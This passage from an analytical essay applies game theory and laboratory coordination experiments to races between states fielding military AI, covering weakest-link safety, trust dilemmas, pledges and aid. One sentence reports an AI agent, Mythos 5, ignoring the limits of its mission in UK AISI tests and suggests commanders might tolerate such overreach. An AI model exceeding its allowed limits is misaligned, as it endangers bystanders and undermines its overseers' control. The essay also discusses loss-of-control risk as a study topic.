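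More players reduce the danger in this model. With five, the two figures fall to about 4% and 32%, because a slightly looser setting is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Polborn holds the strongest desire to win among the players fixed as the group grows, which is why this result differs from the earlier one, where each new fielding state can lower the best common level but cannot raise it. A newcomer who wants to win more than anyone already there could still make things worse.

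The model's weak point is its assumption that all players share a single critical level, which suits a flaw they have in common but not independent risks. Polborn also assumes that the only thing players lose through restraint is strength in the contest. When he considers players who must spend resources to gain strength, those who care much less about winning may stay more cautious than the rest.

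### Races that somebody wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses the race model described earlier, where the fastest team wins and only its safety counts. It examines how the danger depends on hostility between teams and on what they know. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum. Enmity, between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At 1, the team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

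Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. If neither knows any team's capability, including its own, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own capability, weaker teams choose less safety, and the risk is 33%. If both know both capabilities, the risk is 42%, because a leader with a close rival lowers its safety to stay ahead. A leader that is ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers the overall risk from 42% to 23%. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams that know no capabilities, it is 60%, compared with zero for two.

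In the weakest-link game, knowledge helped because a state that could see its rival's safety level could match it. In the race, the teams see each other's capability, and a team that sees its rival is close has a reason to hurry. Two armed forces might therefore do best to reveal their precautions and hide their performance, but that would be hard because a serious test record reveals both.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the strong assumption that the fastest team is certain to win. In their model, two states race to deploy a dangerous military technology, and the state with the better performance is more likely to win, but not certain to. Its chance of winning depends on how decisive the race is. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 98% of the time if it is 20. More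 decisive races are usually more dangerous.

They also find that states compete less when they learn their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so it is usually safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Misjudging a rival can also be harmful. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

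Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety affect the outcome, which matters for armed forces because the side that comes second still fields its systems. The more the loser's precautions count relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes. They attribute this to a public-good effect, in which each side free rides on the other's precautions. The model has only two states, a single prize and capabilities fixed at the start, whereas real military competition has no fixed end.

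A state can also spend on both safety and performance. The blog post *Safety and performance with competing managers* models rivals who buy both, each of whom could independently cause a disaster for all. When safety becomes cheaper, the rivals buy more of it, but they also spend part of the saving on performance. When performance becomes cheaper, they buy more performance and no more safety. This suggests that an armed force with better testing tools would spend part of the saving on faster fielding. If safety gets harder quickly enough as performance rises, making the inputs to both more expensive can increase safety. These results depend on invented cost formulas and, for the most part, on identical players.

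The post also gives a small example in which both players take a risk that leaves them worse off, even though their risks are separate. A risky action triples a player's payoff but brings a separate 50% chance that everyone gets nothing. If both play safe, each gets 1. If only one takes the risk, that player expects 1.5 and the other expects 0.5. Each does better by taking the risk whatever the other does, so both take it and expect 0.75 each.

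All these models combine the desire to win with free riding. Gan's model of three AI companies separates the two and measures how much the desire to win adds to the risk. The result depends on which force is removed first, so Gan averaged over both orders. The desire to win explains 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule if a full-speed race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and 44% if that chance is 25%. Gan also found that one company slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all three, because its rivals slow down only partly. These figures come from a scenario about companies, but they suggest that an account of safety that leaves out rivalry omits about half of the problem.

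### How far ahead the leader is

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) asked in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when two states would hold back from building superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically valuable work. In their model, each state either pauses, which is perfectly safe, or races, which speeds up its development but brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. The outcome depends on the leader's head start, the value of winning, how bad a catastrophe would be and how uncertain the race is.

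They found four situations. In *Preemption* both states race. In *Trust* both pause if each is sure the other will, and otherwise both race. In *Subversion* the leader pauses and the laggard races. In *Safe Harmony* both pause. Their formulas give the boundaries between these situations for a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty. The table shows each boundary as the harm of a catastrophe divided by the benefit of a safe victory, first for two equally capable states and then for a leader that would win 88% of the time if both chose the same policy.

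| Stable outcome | Equal states | Leader well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race (Preemption) | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Leader pauses, laggard races (Subversion) | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause or both race (Trust) | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause (Safe Harmony) | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

When one state is ahead, it becomes easier to restrain, but the laggard becomes harder to restrain. If two states are evenly matched, a mutual pause is stable as long as catastrophe would be at least twice as bad for them as victory would be good. If one state is well ahead, the same catastrophe isn't enough to stop the laggard from racing, because it is far more likely to win by cutting corners than by pausing.

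Subversion is much more dangerous under the weakest-link rule than in this model. With the head start in the table, the racing laggard wins 38% of the time, so the risk is 38% of 15%, or about 6%. Under the weakest-link rule, the laggard's carelessness could cause a catastrophe whether or not it won, so the risk would be the full 15% and the leader's pause would protect nobody.

The assumed 15% risk is based on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. Roussel and colleagues, who chose the 15% figure, also note that typical forecasts of extinction are nearer 5%. If racing carried a 5% risk, a mutual pause between equals would become stable only when a catastrophe was at least 2.9 times as bad as victory is good, compared with 1.6 times at a 15%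 risk. As in the advantage game, states that think the risk is smaller will hold back only if the catastrophe would be worse.

The "pause" in this model is also odd, because a pausing state can still win, which makes it more like careful development than a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore what a losing state might build afterwards, and that real competition unfolds over many moves. They also model a single future invention, while armed forces field hundreds of systems, year after year.

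Other work suggests that hostility determines whether a gap is dangerous. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the model as showing that a wider gap raises the risk between bitter enemies and lowers it between milder rivals. In the laboratory experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race leaned more towards the unsafe option, which is closer to how the bitter enemies behave. The game was abstract, so this is weak evidence about defence ministries.

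### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

Whether rivals need enforcement or only reassurance depends on which game they are in, and writers on AI races disagree about that. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down for safety becomes less secure if the other keeps going. The paper argues that strategic defeat is an immediate danger while misaligned AI is a prospective one. But its formula for security leaves out catastrophe, so it is unsurprising that the states in the model race.

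Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, cites the war in Ukraine as evidence for the same view. Both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on governing such weapons. This shows how quickly states arm when they are fighting for survival. It is weak evidence about a race that could end in a shared catastrophe, because a drone that malfunctions in Ukraine does not endanger distant countries.

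Advocates of an American race to superintelligence assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that this assumption is a reason not to race. A system able to defeat every army could also destroy the state that lost control of it, and an advantage that large would require very rapid progress, which is when control is hardest. They added that a nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before it was finished, and that whoever controlled the finished system could overthrow their own democracy.

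They concluded that the race is a *trust dilemma*, their name for a coordination game in which each side will hold back if it believes the other will. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will.

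In the advantage game, this means that *a* and the risk rise together. If *a* grows from 5 to 20 while the risk stays at 10%, the game changes from a coordination game to a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk also grows from 10% to 30%, the threshold rises to 28 and the game remains a coordination game.

Even so, mistrust alone can cause a race. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds. If it were confident that China would refrain, building would still carry a 10% chance of disaster, but not building would carry almost none.

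*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, bases its answer on how bad doom is relative to how good winning is. If they are equal, the race is a prisoner's dilemma until the chance of doom reaches 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, that threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. In a comment, the post's author added that if a losing side's AI could also cause doom, refusing to build could become the only equilibrium over a wide range of risks. This fits independent risks better than the weakest-link rule, under which a state whose rival is already building gains nothing from restraint, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

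In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show that the race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. The first country to develop artificial general intelligence gets A, the other gets B, and a country that develops carefully while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first. A country therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating against a careful rival. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain exceeds c and a coordination game when the gain is smaller. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, the gain is 16, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is 10 and a coordination game if c is 20.

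Because *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, their model has the same weakest-link form as the advantage game. It also assumes that both countries perceive the same benefits and risks, which excludes the case where one optimistic country draws the other into accelerating. When the countries choose repeatedly, cooperation is easier if the final breakthrough is unlikely in any one round and careful work brings large benefits in the meantime. Each can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. At *a* = 9 in the advantage game, a state gains only 1 by turning careless first and loses 8 in every later round in which both are careless, so even an impatient state might stay careful. The threat works only if the rival would notice the carelessness. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise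 found that adding cumulative existential risk to the race could create conditions for cooperation.

The disagreement here is less about logic than about the sizes of the military edge and the added risk. An army that fields a faster targeting system gains a real edge, and the added risk to uninvolved countries may be close to zero, so fear of a shared catastrophe gives it little reason to wait. For a cyber agent that could spread worldwide, or software in the nuclear warning chain, the expected loss may well exceed any edge. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle such dilemmas, similarly treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for the coordination game. Katzke and Futerman limit their argument to superintelligence. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because military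 and civilian uses look so alike, and they suggest separate agreements for uses such as autonomous drones and automated cyberwarfare.

How much a government stands to gain or lose is also a matter of perception. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found lagging behind a rival unacceptable. In the advantage game, a government that considers being overtaken half as bad as a global catastrophe has an *a* of 50, and it expects to gain from carelessness whenever it believes the risk is below 52%.

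### When an unsafe weapon is a bad weapon

The advantage game assumes that a careless system fights at least as well as a careful one, which is often false. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the argument that states have rarely used biological weapons, even though the treaty against them is weak, because these weapons are so likely to infect the user. A general who expects a drone swarm to attack friendly troops has a similar reason to keep testing it.

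Competition can therefore reward care. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that competition does not always reduce safety, and lists the benefits of reliable systems among the factors that can change the outcome. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that competition can reward careful companies, because customers who can tell which product is safer will pay more for it, and a company that enters a market second can learn from the first one's mistakes. They added that AI development may be a perpetual race with no final prize. An advantage that lasts only until the rival's next upgrade is worth less than the permanent victory assumed in most race models.

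Suppose that *a* is 9 and that a careless system also fails in battle often enough to lower its owner's payoff by 3. If the other state is careful, a state now gets −4 from being careless and −2 from being careful, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game again. This makes mutual care possible but does not make it likely, because each state still needs to be at least 80% confident that the other is careful before it will choose care.

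An army has its own reasons to fix faults that hurt its troops, but fewer to take precautions that mostly protect other countries. Those precautions also tend to reduce capability, and armies don't learn their value in combat, because the catastrophe they guard against may never happen. Some precautions serve both the army and other countries. An agent that ignores the limits of its mission, as Mythos 5 did in UK AISI's tests, endangers bystanders and serves its commander badly. But a commander might accept an agent that exceeds its limits if doing so hurts the enemy.

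### What Washington and Beijing have said about speed

In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy memorandum telling his department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater danger than imperfect alignment. He also wanted the newest commercial AI models available to military users within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for separate military testing. In terms of the advantage game, he judged that *a* was above the threshold.

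Older American rules, by contrast, encourage caution. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 requires that autonomous weapons be tested realistically and that they let commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. But it exempts autonomous cyber capabilities, which are among the systems most likely to harm countries outside a conflict.

American civilian policy also does not restrict the speed of AI development. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Four of them, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, were the companies that won Pentagon contracts in 2025. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. In his model it does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up as it would without the accord.

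Chinese official documents favour both speed and caution. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, adopted in October 2025, call for faster development of "intelligentised" forces, the Chinese military's term for forces built around AI. In diplomacy, Beijing urges restraint. It asked states in a 2021 position paper on military AI to keep weapons under human control and avoid seeking absolute military advantage, and it called for prudence and human control again in its November 2025 arms-control white paper. Neither policy establishes whether speed or caution should take priority when testing would delay a weapon. The lack of a stated priority is weak evidence of caution, since a government that put speed first would have good reason not to announce it.

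Public statements can also affect whether states choose to be careful. If *a* is 4, each state needs to be 60% confident that the other is careful before care makes sense. A minister who announces that speed outweighs alignment gives a rival reason to be less confident, even if the ministry's engineers go on testing just as thoroughly. Beijing's calls for prudence do little to raise Washington's confidence, because American officials cannot see how the People's Liberation Army tests its systems.

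## How people behave in weakest-link experiments

States A and B could settle at any common safety level from 0 to 3, and theory does not firmly predict which one. Since the 1980s, economists have paid volunteers to play games with the same structure. The players are mostly university students playing for small sums, so the results show how people respond to the weakest-link rule but are only indirect evidence about governments.

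In 1989 Hirshleifer and Glenn Harrison ran one of the earliest tests, in which people contributed to a public good under the summation, weakest-link and best-shot rules. When one player chose first and the other saw the choice, behaviour followed the theory closely, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot. Varian had assumed the same order of moves when he argued that A and B would reach level 3. When the players chose at the same time, they got only part of the way to the ideal.

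### Groups of fifteen and groups of two

The gloomier evidence comes from John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, whose 1990 experiments used groups of 14 to 16 students. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, sets out their design. In each round every player picked a whole number from 1 to 7, called an effort, without talking to anyone. Each then earned:

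payoff = $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort) + $0.60

Economists call this the *minimum-effort game*. Some of its payoffs are:

| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Any effort level is an equilibrium if all players choose it, for the same reason as with A and B. The players have identical stakes and all do best when everyone chooses 7, so a conflict of interest cannot explain a failure to reach it.

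The large groups still failed, with players' first choices varying widely and 72% of players choosing the lowest effort within ten rounds. The researchers then removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 could never lose money. Immediately, 84% of players chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did, so they understood the game. When the researchers restored the cost, 84% were at effort 1 within five rounds, even though they had just seen one another choose 7.

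A player who picks 7 earns $1.30 if everyone else does too and $0.10 if anyone picks 1. Picking 1 earns $0.70 for certain. If the others choose only between 7 and 1, then 7 has the higher expected payoff when the chance that all of them choose it is above one-half. A player in a pair therefore needs to be more than 50% confident that the other person will choose 7, while a player in a group of 15 needs to be about 95% confident in each of the 14 others, if their choices are independent. In a large group, it can be reasonable to choose 1 even when each of the other players will probably choose 7.

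Pairs did much better when the same two people stayed together, and 90% of those players reached 7 within seven rounds. When the researchers reshuffled the pairs every round, choices drifted with no clear trend. In a fixed pair, a player who keeps choosing a high number for a round or two after a disappointing result may lead the partner to choose a higher one, which makes it worth accepting lower earnings in the meantime, whereas in a group of 15 the others would hardly notice one person doing this.

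Two other variations help explain why effort fell to the lowest level. In most sessions, players learned only the lowest effort after each round. In a few, they learned everyone's, which made little difference. When the payoff depended on the group's median choice instead of its lowest, groups of nine settled at whatever median they had produced in the first round. They often missed the best outcome, but they did not slide to the bottom. The slide came from the minimum rule, under which one low choice is enough to lower the result for the whole group.

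### Why the cost of care matters

As long as a unit of effort costs less than it is worth, neither its cost nor the size of the group changes the set of equilibria. Yet both affect what people do. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, explained this by assuming that people make mistakes, and make a mistake less often the more it costs them.

Let *c* be the cost of one unit of effort, as a share of what each player gains when the group's lowest effort rises by one unit. If two players are choosing the same effort level, a player who goes one unit higher wastes *c*, while a player who goes one unit lower saves *c* but loses 1, for a net loss of 1 − *c*. When *c* is below one-half, going too low loses more than going too high, so people tend to err upwards and their partners follow. When *c* is above one-half, they tend to err downwards.

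In a group of *n*, an extra unit of effort helps only if all the other *n* − 1 players are higher. If each of them has probability F of not being higher, and a unit of effort costs *c*, the expected gain from the extra unit is (1 − F)ⁿ⁻¹ − *c*. The first term shrinks quickly as the group grows. Using this method, Anderson and colleagues predicted a single pattern of choices instead of a range of equilibria. As mistakes become rarer, the predicted choices approach the highest effort when *n* × *c* is below 1 and the lowest when it is above 1.

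In the 1990 experiments, *c* was one-half, so *n* × *c* was between 7 and 8 for the large groups, and their choices fell to the lowest level. For pairs, *n* × *c* was exactly 1, where the theory favours neither direction, and the choices of the reshuffled pairs drifted.

Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, tested the idea away from that borderline. University of Virginia students, paired anew in each of ten rounds, chose any effort from 110 to 170. Each earned the lower of the two efforts in pennies, minus a cost for each unit of their own effort. Average effort began near the middle of the range in both versions. By the last three rounds it had risen to 159 when each unit cost a quarter of a penny and fallen to 126 when each unit cost three-quarters of a penny. A theory in which players match the lowest effort they expect would predict no difference.

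Groups of three were a harder test because the researchers had estimated how error-prone people are from pairs alone. With a cost of one-tenth (*n* × *c* = 0.3), effort rose to the top of the range and stayed there, above the predicted average of 154. With a cost of one-half (*n* × *c* = 1.5), effort fell and ended close to the prediction of 129. In 1994 Marc Knez and Colin Camerer had found that coordination fell most sharply between two players and three. They thought that a third player forces everyone to guess what the others believe about each other. That may be part of the explanation, but Goeree and Holt showed that groups of three can do very well when the cost of effort is low.

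The two hypothetical testing programmes cost 3 each and are worth 4 to each state if both go ahead. That makes *c* three-quarters and *n* × *c* 1.5, so this account predicts that neither state will test, even though mutual testing is an equilibrium. If each programme cost 1 instead, *n* × *c* would be one-half and both states would probably test. Cheaper precautions can therefore raise safety even where every state already prefers mutual care, because a state loses less if it takes precautions and its rival does not.

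### What raises the minimum

Several changes to the game help groups escape low effort, including a larger reward for coordinating. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper found in 2006 that raising this reward weakened the pull towards bad equilibria, which fits the account above because a larger reward lowers *c*.

Talking beforehand usually helps too, though the benefit may shrink as groups grow. In Barbieri and Malueg's theory, crude messages could be useless because players with different private costs had a reason to exaggerate. Players in the laboratory game have the same known costs, so they have less reason to mislead others by promising to choose 7, though believing such a promise still carries some risk.

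*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber 2006) starts from the observation that groups that began large had never coordinated well in the laboratory, although many large organisations do. Weber's payoffs were all 40 cents lower than the 1990 payoffs, so a player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 lost 30 cents. He started with small groups, which find it easier to reach a high level, and added people who knew how the group had played so far. Some groups kept their high level as they became large. Newcomers who expect others to make a high effort have good reason to do the same, which confirms the expectation. Slow growth matters because adding many newcomers at once makes it more likely that one of them will doubt that the others will make a high effort.

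In *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), Arno Riedl, Ingrid Rohde and Martin Strobel let players choose whom to interact with. Medium-sized and large groups then reached the fully efficient level, and welfare was 40% to 60% higher than when players had no such choice. Players achieved this by excluding anyone who chose low effort, which worked even when the excluded person lost nothing material.

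This is the most encouraging result in the literature, but its most important part cannot be copied for a global catastrophe. In the game, a player who drops a careless partner no longer suffers from that partner's low effort, but a state that breaks off relations with a careless rival is still exposed to the rival's failures. Exclusion might still affect the excluded state, if other states have some club it wants to be in.

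Giving a group a leader is less reliable. In a weak-link experiment that did this, a significant number of groups improved, but most stayed at low efficiency despite their leader's efforts. Leaders who volunteered did no better than leaders chosen at random. A government that announces high standards should not expect its example alone to do much to raise the standards of others.

Some economists regard these coordination failures as the normal result. Others argue that they are the exception both in the laboratory and outside it, because real groups usually have some of the help that the 1990 players lacked. Firms, for instance, do not seem to become steadily less efficient, as the experiments might suggest they would.

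### When nobody knows how much is enough

Players in these games had a table showing exactly what each effort was worth, but nobody has such a table for AI safety. Catastrophe may become likely below some level of care, as in Polborn's contest, but no government knows what that level is. Economists studying climate change have run experiments on hidden thresholds of this kind.

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) describes an experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues in which six players each received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. Players kept whatever they had left if the fund reached €120, and otherwise each had a 90% chance of losing it. If everyone gives €2 a round, each player is certain to keep €20, and if nobody gives anything, each keeps €4 on average. Both outcomes are equilibria. Only five of the ten groups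 reached the target.

Barrett blamed the failures mainly on the ban on communication. He argued that if the threshold is known and crossing it would be bad enough, a treaty can coordinate countries quite easily, because no country gains by dropping out and causing a disaster. If the threshold is uncertain, a small cut in one country's effort raises the chance of disaster only slightly, so each country is tempted to cut a little and the free-rider problem returns. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect.

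Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with groups of ten who could make proposals and pledges. About 80% of groups reached the threshold when they knew what it was. Only 7% did when it could lie anywhere in a wide range, and in a later experiment no group reached it even when the range was narrow. The players contributed only about half of what they had pledged. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a version modelled on the Paris climate agreement, in which players also reviewed each other's pledges. They set higher goals and promised more, but gave barely more than they otherwise would have.

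These experiments all used the summation rule. Economists at the universities of Gothenburg and Hamburg designed an experiment to repeat Barrett and Dannenberg's test and add a weakest-link version, registered as *Threshold public good games under uncertainty with different summation technologies*. They ran it in Vienna with 580 students in groups of ten. Each player had 20 tokens and lost €15 if the group fell short. Under summation, the group's total had to reach the threshold, while under the weakest-link rule every player had to contribute at least one-tenth of it.

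In theory, the weakest-link groups had the advantage. Under that rule, each player's choice still matters a great deal when the threshold is uncertain, so high contributions remain an equilibrium, whereas under summation they do not if the threshold's possible range is wide. The table gives the average chance that a group reached the threshold after its members had exchanged pledges.

| Threshold per player | Weakest link | Summation |
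|---|---|---|
| Known to be 15 | 90% | 60% |
| Between 14 and 16 | 46% | 74% |
| Between 10 and 20 | 15% | 50% |

Players coordinated well under the weakest-link rule when they knew the threshold, and 99% gave at least 15 tokens. Uncertainty about the threshold undermined this coordination, even though average contributions hardly changed, because about 5% of players now gave nothing. At that rate, about 40% of groups of ten will contain at least one player who gives nothing. The other nine can make up for this at least partly under summation, but not under the weakest-link rule.

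Pledges helped a lot in every version. Before players could exchange pledges, only 30% of weakest-link groups reached the known threshold, and with the wide range the chance was 2%. Most of the Vienna players also kept their pledges or came close, which probably explains why uncertainty did little harm to the summation groups here but a lot in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. Barrett and Dannenberg's players may have kept their pledges less well because they had practised for five rounds and could have learned how little others' behaviour matched their promises, and states also have long experience of each other's promises.

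A separate experiment, in which contributions were added together, found that uncertainty did the most damage when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. AI safety has the same problem, because officials have no agreed probabilities for how much testing is enough. Groups coped better when members showed early that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly.

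### From students to states

The small number of players is the most encouraging factor for military AI. Few states field advanced systems, and fewer still field the kinds that could harm every country. In the payoff table used in 1990, a member of a group of five needs to be about 84% confident in each of the others, compared with 95% in a group of 15. These states also face the same rivals for decades, so they are more like the fixed pairs in experiments than the reshuffled ones.

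That advantage will shrink if the group grows. In the theory with known stakes, a new fielding state did no harm if it was like the others. The experiments suggest that it does harm anyway, because everyone has to trust one more state. But the group is growing from a small start, as in Weber's successful experiments. If the current fielding states settled on high standards before others joined, newcomers might expect high standards and keep to them. No experiment has tested this on governments, and the current fielding states have not yet settled on high standards.

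Secrecy takes away much of what helped the fixed pairs, who saw the result of every round and could learn that their partner was reliable. A defence ministry does not see such results, and years without a catastrophe could be due to either care or luck. Secrecy could also slow a collapse, since the large groups reduced their effort after seeing how low the minimum was. But a ministry that assumes others are careless could cut back on safety without any evidence.

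In another experiment, players could bargain afterwards over how to divide the proceeds of a weakest-link project. This raised effort, presumably because players could reward those who had worked hard. When individual efforts were hidden, average effort fell almost to the level of groups that could not bargain. Rewards for care, like threats against carelessness, depend on someone being able to see how careful people are.

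The timing of information also matters. Telling the 1990 players what everyone had chosen in the previous round helped them little, but Harrison and Hirshleifer's players did well when one saw the other's choice before choosing. If the same holds for states, an inspection that confirms a rival's current precautions is more useful than an accurate record of its past ones.

The stakes are vastly larger for states than in experiments, but the theory of mistakes suggests that this would make only some groups more careful. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand makes mistakes rarer but leaves *c* unchanged, so groups with *n* × *c* below 1 should do better and groups above 1 should do worse. High stakes do not help if careful states' losses when rivals cheat rise in proportion to their gains from mutual care.

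Governments also cannot learn by repetition, because a real catastrophe would happen only once. Students who fell to effort 1 lost a few dollars over two hours and could try again. The Vienna experiment is closer to the real situation than the older ones because its players got no results between rounds. Without pledges, its weakest-link groups mostly failed.

Rivalry is the largest difference, since nobody in the minimum-effort game profits from another player's low payoff. In the advantage game, being careful lowers a state's payoff by 2 and prevents an expected loss of 10, so without a military edge *c* is one-fifth, and two states should easily manage mutual care. Mutual care remains an equilibrium until the edge reaches 8. But once the edge passes 3, carelessness is the safer choice for a state that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless. By the reasoning that Goeree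 and Holt tested, players would start sliding towards carelessness at that point, long before the edge reached 8 and the game became a prisoner's dilemma.

Experiments that add rivalry give mixed evidence on what might help. Giving players a shared group identity raised their effort to the best level in conditions where it would normally have collapsed, which is promising for allies but much less so for adversaries. When two groups competed, each with its own weakest link, letting members talk within their own group made the overall outcome worse. Talks confined to NATO, or to China and its partners, could similarly worsen the overall outcome by making each side better organised for the AI race.

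## Helping the least careful state become safer

At a common safety level of 3, state A wants more protection, but raising its own level to 4 would cost it another 7 and add no protection while B stayed at 3. If both states moved to 4, A would gain a net 3 and B would lose a net 1, so any payment from A to B between 1 and 3 would leave both better off. With a payment of 2, A ends with 22 instead of 21 and B with 10 instead of 9.

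Paying for a careless state's safety can also make sense when overall safety does not depend only on the least careful state. With the separate risks of 1% and 10% used earlier, halving the careless state's risk lowers the total risk eleven times as much as halving the careful state's. The careful state should therefore spend its next unit of money on the careless state's safety, unless halving that risk costs more than eleven times as much as halving its own. Such a large difference in cost seems unlikely, since a careless state has probably skipped some of the cheapest precautions, though nobody has measured this for military AI.

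Payments help only because the states differ. Two equal states already agree on how much safety to provide, so neither would gain by paying the other to do more. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods argues more generally that when countries are very different, some will probably have to compensate others, which can make a public good easier to supply.

### Money and help in kind

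If A gives B 2 with no conditions, B keeps the money and stays at safety level 3, because the gift changes neither the cost nor the benefit to B of another unit of safety. If A instead offers to pay a quarter of B's whole safety budget, B goes up to 4, but A pays 4 and gains only 3. A does better by offering 2 for each unit of safety above 3. B then goes to exactly 4 and A pays 2. To make that offer, A has to know that B would have reached 3 without help. B has a reason to claim that it would have stopped at 2, which would double A's payment, and a ministry that hides its test records can make that claim without being caught.

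A could instead supply the safety itself, by sending engineers or equipment. *Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) compares these two forms of help. In the A and B example, help in kind brings back free riding. If A can build B's precautions at the same cost as B, then B can do nothing, because A would rather pay for both states to reach level 2.5 than leave both at zero. A then ends with 12.5 and B with 15, whereas A would end with 21 and B with 9 if B paid for its own precautions.

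This trap arises only if A can do B's work for it. Help in kind looks better when it supplies something B could not make, and better still when A has already made it, because copying a finished test method takes almost no resources. Help in kind is also harder to divert than cash. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) compared transfers of income with transfers in kind in a laboratory experiment and found that the difference in size between the countries mattered.

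### A state that cannot and a state that will not

B stops at 3 because it has less to gain from safety than A. Suppose another state, D, has the same stakes as A but costs two-thirds higher, because it has few engineers and no test ranges. D also stops at 3. If A gives D tools and training that bring its costs down to A's level, D chooses to go up to 5, and A's net gain rises from 21 to 25. A doesn't have to pay D again the next year or check what D would have done without the help.

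Cheaper tools do much less for a state that is careless in order to gain a military advantage. In the advantage game, a state with a careful rival became careless once the military edge passed 8. Giving it the precautions for free would raise that threshold only to 10. For a state that believes the risk is 3%, the threshold would rise from 1 to 3.

The United States is not short of engineers, and Hegseth's memorandum presents speed as a choice. Nobody outside the Chinese government can be very confident whether China's armed forces lack testing capacity or simply want to move fast. Aid seems best suited to countries that may field dangerous systems later, such as those fighting smaller wars with too few staff. Helping them has some value even for great powers that will not slow down themselves, because a newcomer can lower the best level of safety that everyone else can reach.

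### How smallpox eradication nearly ran out of money

Smallpox is the best-documented case of rich countries paying to strengthen the weakest link. When the World Health Organization intensified its campaign in 1967, the disease was endemic in 31 countries and territories, most of them very poor. Countries that had eliminated it could still be reinfected, as Barrett notes Botswana was from South Africa.

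Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, argues that theory gives no reason to expect free riding at either stage. Endemic countries had good reason to eliminate smallpox, and other countries had good reason to help those that lacked the capacity, but they were slow to help. The campaign cost $23 million a year between 1967 and 1979, according to the Center for Global Development. Donors provided $98 million in total and endemic countries $200 million.

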